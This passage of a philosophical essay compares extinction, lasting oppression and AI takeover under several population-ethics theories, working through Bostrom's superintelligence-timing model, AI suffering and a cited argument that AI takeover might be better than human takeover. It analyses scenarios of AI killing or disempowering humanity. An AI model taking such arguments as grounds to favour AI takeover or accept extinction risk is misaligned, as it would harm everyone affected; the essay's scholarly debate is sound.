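| Equivalence | Terrible | Not bad | Makes no difference |
| Further-loss | Terrible | Very bad | A further loss, perhaps much larger than the deaths |
| Pro-extinctionist | Terrible | Usually welcome | An improvement |

Almost everyone, including most pro-extinctionists, condemns the violence, although a few fringe groups have called for it. If the killing were instant and painless, supporters of an equivalence view would have to decide whether death harms the person who dies. Epicureans thought it did not, but most people disagree. The views differ more clearly on the second scenario. The Victorian utilitarian Henry Sidgwick saw nothing wrong with one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest conceivable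 crime.

A pro-extinctionist can agree that killing everyone would be wrong and still rank the resulting empty world as better. An equivalence view avoids this conclusion because it treats an empty world as neither good nor bad.

Critics have asked why these should be the main positions and complained that imagined superintelligences distract people from threats for which there is better evidence. The second complaint is about how much attention AI deserves, not how to rank outcomes. The first has some merit, because the theories in this debate can't be assigned to one group without specifying the future that extinction would replace. The simplest Asymmetry gives the same verdict as an equivalence view if all later lives would be worth living, but it becomes pro-extinctionist if even one would be miserable. The harm-minimising view can also change groups when a new option becomes available.

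### A wager on behalf of the living

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) adopts a person-affecting perspective that counts only the interests of people who already exist. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die and about 170,000 people die every day.

His simplest model assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence. If the launch succeeds, medicine keeps everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. That is about 0.07 per cent a year, which gives a life expectancy of roughly 1,400 years. If the launch fails, everyone dies at once. With *x* as the chance of failure, launching raises life expectancy when:

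(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − *x* > 1/35, or about 2.9 per cent, so *x* can be as high as 97 per cent. The result depends mostly on the assumed gain in lifespan. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the condition would be (1 − *x*) × 60 > 40, and the highest acceptable risk would be 33 per cent.

Later models in the paper allow for waiting while researchers make the AI safer. If the risk starts at 50 per cent and falls by 5 per cent of its current level each year, the best choice under Bostrom's formula is to wait just under nine years and launch with a risk of about 32 per cent. Further delay would make the launch safer, but too many living people would die before it. Discounting distant years, or valuing the thousandth year of a life less than the tenth, generally leads to more cautious results. Bostrom doesn't claim that any of the models implies a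 policy, and he leaves the impersonal perspective for later work.

On the total view, the balance would be very different, because people who died during a delay would have successors, whereas extinction would prevent all later generations. Bostrom notes his earlier finding that, from an impersonal perspective, even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction.

A footnote in the paper shows how little weight the model gives to an empty world. Bostrom allows *x* to stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies, so the model treats a 97 per cent chance that everybody dies as equivalent to the certain death of 97 per cent of people, with the remaining 240 million living for 1,400 years each. Most people would call the second plan mass murder, but its survivors could have descendants, which gives anyone who cares at all about humanity's future a reason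 to think the first plan is worse. A defender of the model could answer that killing some people to benefit others violates their rights in a way that a risk shared by everyone does not. That answer makes the first plan look better, but it appeals to something other than life expectancy.

In *Full speed ahead!*, Haggstrom objects to counting only people alive today and suspects that readers will treat the results as advice despite Bostrom's disclaimer. He thinks most people would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for a very long life, and notes that Bostrom's analysis excludes his own concern for future generations. He also complains that Bostrom's paper does not discuss consent, and proposes that nobody should build superintelligence without the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population.

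The objection about consent is stronger, because it applies even if we grant that only existing people matter. The paper's estimates cover what would be good for those people, but not whether they consent, and a surgeon needs a patient's permission even when the prognosis is favourable. The objection about future generations can also be put in person-affecting terms. If living people want humanity to continue, extinction frustrates one of their aims, as Scheffler's account of the need for successors implies.

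### When survival is worse than death

Bostrom's model becomes more relevant to oppression when he adds quality of life. Let *q*₀ be the quality of life now and *q*₁ the quality after a successful launch. Launching then raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 × *q*₁ > 40 × *q*₀

Bostrom stipulates that both qualities, *q*₀ and *q*₁, are positive, though the arithmetic does not require it. An AI that kept people alive under a permanent tyranny might make *q*₁ very low or negative. The table extends the model to such cases, with *q*₀ set at 1.

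| Quality after launch | Value of surviving, in years at today's quality | Highest acceptable risk of death | After a launch, which is better for the living? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2,800 | 98.6% | Surviving |
| 1 | 1,400 | 97.1% | Surviving |
| 0.1 | 140 | 71.4% | Surviving |
| 0.02 | 28 | Launching is never worth it | Surviving |
| −0.1 | −140 | Launching is never worth it | Dying |

The fourth row describes a future like Oppressed, where life remains worth living. People would have been better off without the launch, but once it has happened they are still better off alive. In the last row, they would be better off dead. If a launch were certain to lead to that future, a higher chance of immediate death would be an improvement, so even a theory that gives no weight to people not yet born can rank extinction above survival.

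Bostrom's own formula, which solves for *x*, is misleading in this row. A negative *q*₁ gives a risk limit above 100 per cent, which makes launching seem acceptable at any level of risk. This is wrong because dividing an inequality by a negative number reverses it. The original inequality avoids the problem because its left side is negative and so can't exceed 40.

A realistic decision would involve a chance of each outcome. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance of 1,400 years at today's quality, a 40 per cent chance of death and a 10 per cent chance of 1,400 years at a quality of −5. The good outcome contributes 700 years and the terrible one subtracts 700, so the launch has an expected value of zero and people should prefer their 40 years. In a model with only success and death, the same launch would be worth 700 years or more.

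These figures assume that the victims cannot escape, even by dying. They also require a judgment about where the zero point of welfare is, and outsiders may set it too high. Bostrom cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year of life in exchange for excellent health. The people who made decisions for them underestimated how much they wanted to live.

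Very long lives would also weaken the non-identity problem. If people alive today were still living under a tyranny two centuries from now, they could complain that it had made them worse off than they would have been under freedom, and explaining that complaint would not require a theory of counterparts or thresholds.

But Bostrom's perspective would give no weight to present people's descendants. Suppose present people have the same long and happy lives whatever happens, and a hundred later people either each live at welfare −4 (Miserable) or never exist (Empty). If only existing people count, Miserable ties with Empty. A theory that gives full weight to whoever comes to exist ranks Miserable below Empty by 400. Bostrom's perspective avoids ranking extinction higher for the sake of future victims only because it gives their suffering no weight.

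### If the successors can suffer

If an AI wiped out humanity, machines would probably remain. If those machines were conscious, they could be victims too, so a victim-based theory could not treat the future as empty. Some writers on the long-term future define "human" to include artificial descendants with a comparable moral status, so replacing our species with conscious AI might not count as extinction. Even under that definition, the AI would have harmed the people it killed, and the descendants' lives might not be good.

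In *AAAI* ("an Argument Against Artificial Intelligence"), Beckers argues that the risk of AI suffering is a reason to ban conscious AI altogether. If intelligence can far exceed the human level, Beckers sees no reason to deny that suffering could too, and calls this "supersuffering". The total could be huge even if no single mind suffered more intensely than a person, because owners could make billions of copies and a fast-running AI might experience years of misery in a few seconds. A fault in the code could cause such suffering before anyone noticed.

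Beckers considers whether the possibility of extreme pleasure could make up for the risk. Most people think it would be wrong to press a button that has a 50 per cent chance of breaking a stranger's leg and a 50 per cent chance of healing someone else's broken leg. Beckers takes this to show that avoiding suffering is more important than creating pleasure. The example isn't ideal for that purpose, since both strangers already exist and healing a leg also relieves suffering. People may instead be objecting to harming someone without consent.

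The argument also relies on the assumption, which Beckers takes for granted, that a policy certain to end humanity is unacceptable. Humanity can be certain of avoiding AI suffering by never creating conscious AI, but it could also avoid all future human suffering by having no children. An antinatalist would reject the exemption for humans and apply the same reasoning to both kinds of mind. A defender of the exemption can reply that living people have a stake in having human successors but could do without conscious machines.

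We can compare several of these futures by supposing that humans die out quietly, with present people at +8 as before, and machines take over. The last two rows are human futures from the earlier examples.

| Future | Later conscious beings | Total view | Simplest Asymmetry | Threshold harm, with a threshold of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconscious machines | none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mostly happy AI | 990 AI systems at +8, ten at −8 | 7,840 | −80 | 130 |
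| Suffering AI | 1,000 AI systems at −4 | −4,000 | −4,000 | 9,000 |
| Oppressed | 100 people at +2 | 200 | 0 | 300 |
| Miserable | 100 people at −4 | −400 | −400 | 900 |

If the machines are unconscious, their future is equivalent to Empty. If they suffer, all three theories rank their future below even Miserable, because it has ten times as many victims. A person who prefers extinction to a tyranny for the victims' sake may therefore have to reverse that preference when AI causes the extinction. The theories disagree about a future in which mostly happy AI replaces humans. The simplest Asymmetry ranks it below Oppressed because of its ten miserable systems, while the threshold theory ranks it above Oppressed because a hundred people in Oppressed fall short of a decent life.

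To use these numbers, we must also assume that we could place an AI's welfare on the same scale as a person's. As Sotala and Gloor acknowledge, nobody yet knows what consciousness requires. If suffering depends on a specific kind of self-model, few machines might be capable of it. But even a small chance that AI systems are conscious could be important if there are enough of them. A trillion AI systems with a one-in-a-hundred chance of being conscious and living at −4 have the same expected welfare as ten billion people who are certain to live at −4. Someone who doubts that expected values should settle such questions might give the people priority because they can certainly suffer.

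AI suffering could also spoil a future that looked excellent for humans. If the hundred people in Free relied on a thousand conscious machines at −4 each, their world would score 800 − 4,000 = −3,200 on the total view, below Empty. Bostrom's paper leaves out the moral status of digital minds, and its person-affecting perspective would also exclude machines that don't exist yet. The obvious remedy is to build machines that can't suffer, or not to build conscious ones, and neither requires human extinction. To prevent such suffering, Metzinger has long called for a moratorium on creating artificial consciousness.

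A machine designed to enjoy obedience is a harder case. It would have no frustrated wish for freedom, and its welfare might be +8. On a view that counts only welfare, it would not be a victim. Someone who thinks freedom matters apart from welfare would have to decide whether the threshold for people also applies to the machine. That would depend on whether obedience frustrated any interest the machine had in directing its own life.

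### Extinction or lasting oppression

The Effective Altruism Forum article *stable totalitarianism an overview* defines stable totalitarianism as a totalitarian regime that keeps its power for centuries or millennia. It calls this a fate as bad as extinction or even worse, because millions or billions of people would be trapped with very little hope of recovery.

The loss of hope doesn't make a permanent regime worse than extinction on every theory. Suppose the alternative was Free, worth 800 on the total view. A permanent regime in which the later people live at +2 is worth 200, so it loses 600, while extinction loses all 800. On the total view, the regime is a disaster but a smaller one than extinction. To rank it below extinction, the article's readers would need to believe that terror pushes most lives below zero, or accept a theory on which people who fall short of a decent life count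 against an outcome even if they are glad to be alive. A regime with mass violence and intrusive policing might well push most lives below zero, but a more comfortable one would not.

It may also matter who takes control. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* argues that future AI systems will plausibly live up to human moral standards better than a randomly selected person would. It describes current models as more patient, honest and selfless than people. It concedes that future systems could be less nice, because they will be trained more heavily to act independently for economic gain. People who seize absolute power are unlikely to be typical, so comparing AI with a randomly selected person may be too favourable to the human side.

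Besides good character, this ranking depends on whether whoever takes power has a use for people. A human dictator will usually want subjects, so a human takeover is likely to leave a populated future. An AI that had no use for people might kill them all, which a victim-based theorist could rank above a long dictatorship if nothing conscious remained. An AI takeover could also permanently disempower people without killing anyone. Sienicki and Sienicki describe how people could transfer important decisions to AI and gradually lose the ability to take them back. They point out that anyone predicting extinction has to show more, including why nobody could intervene and why scattered groups of people could not survive and adapt. Evidence that AI is taking over human decisions is therefore better evidence for a degraded future than for an empty one.

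Suppose the choice is between a human dictatorship that is certain to produce Oppressed and an AI takeover that ends humanity quietly. If the takeover would leave only unconscious machines, the threshold theory ranks it higher, because it involves no harm and Oppressed involves a harm of 300. But if the takeover might produce the thousand suffering AI systems, its expected harm is 9,000 times the chance of that outcome. Once that chance exceeds one in thirty, the expected harm is above 300 and the theory ranks the dictatorship higher. On the simplest Asymmetry, Oppressed has no victims, so any chance of suffering machines is enough to rank the dictatorship higher.
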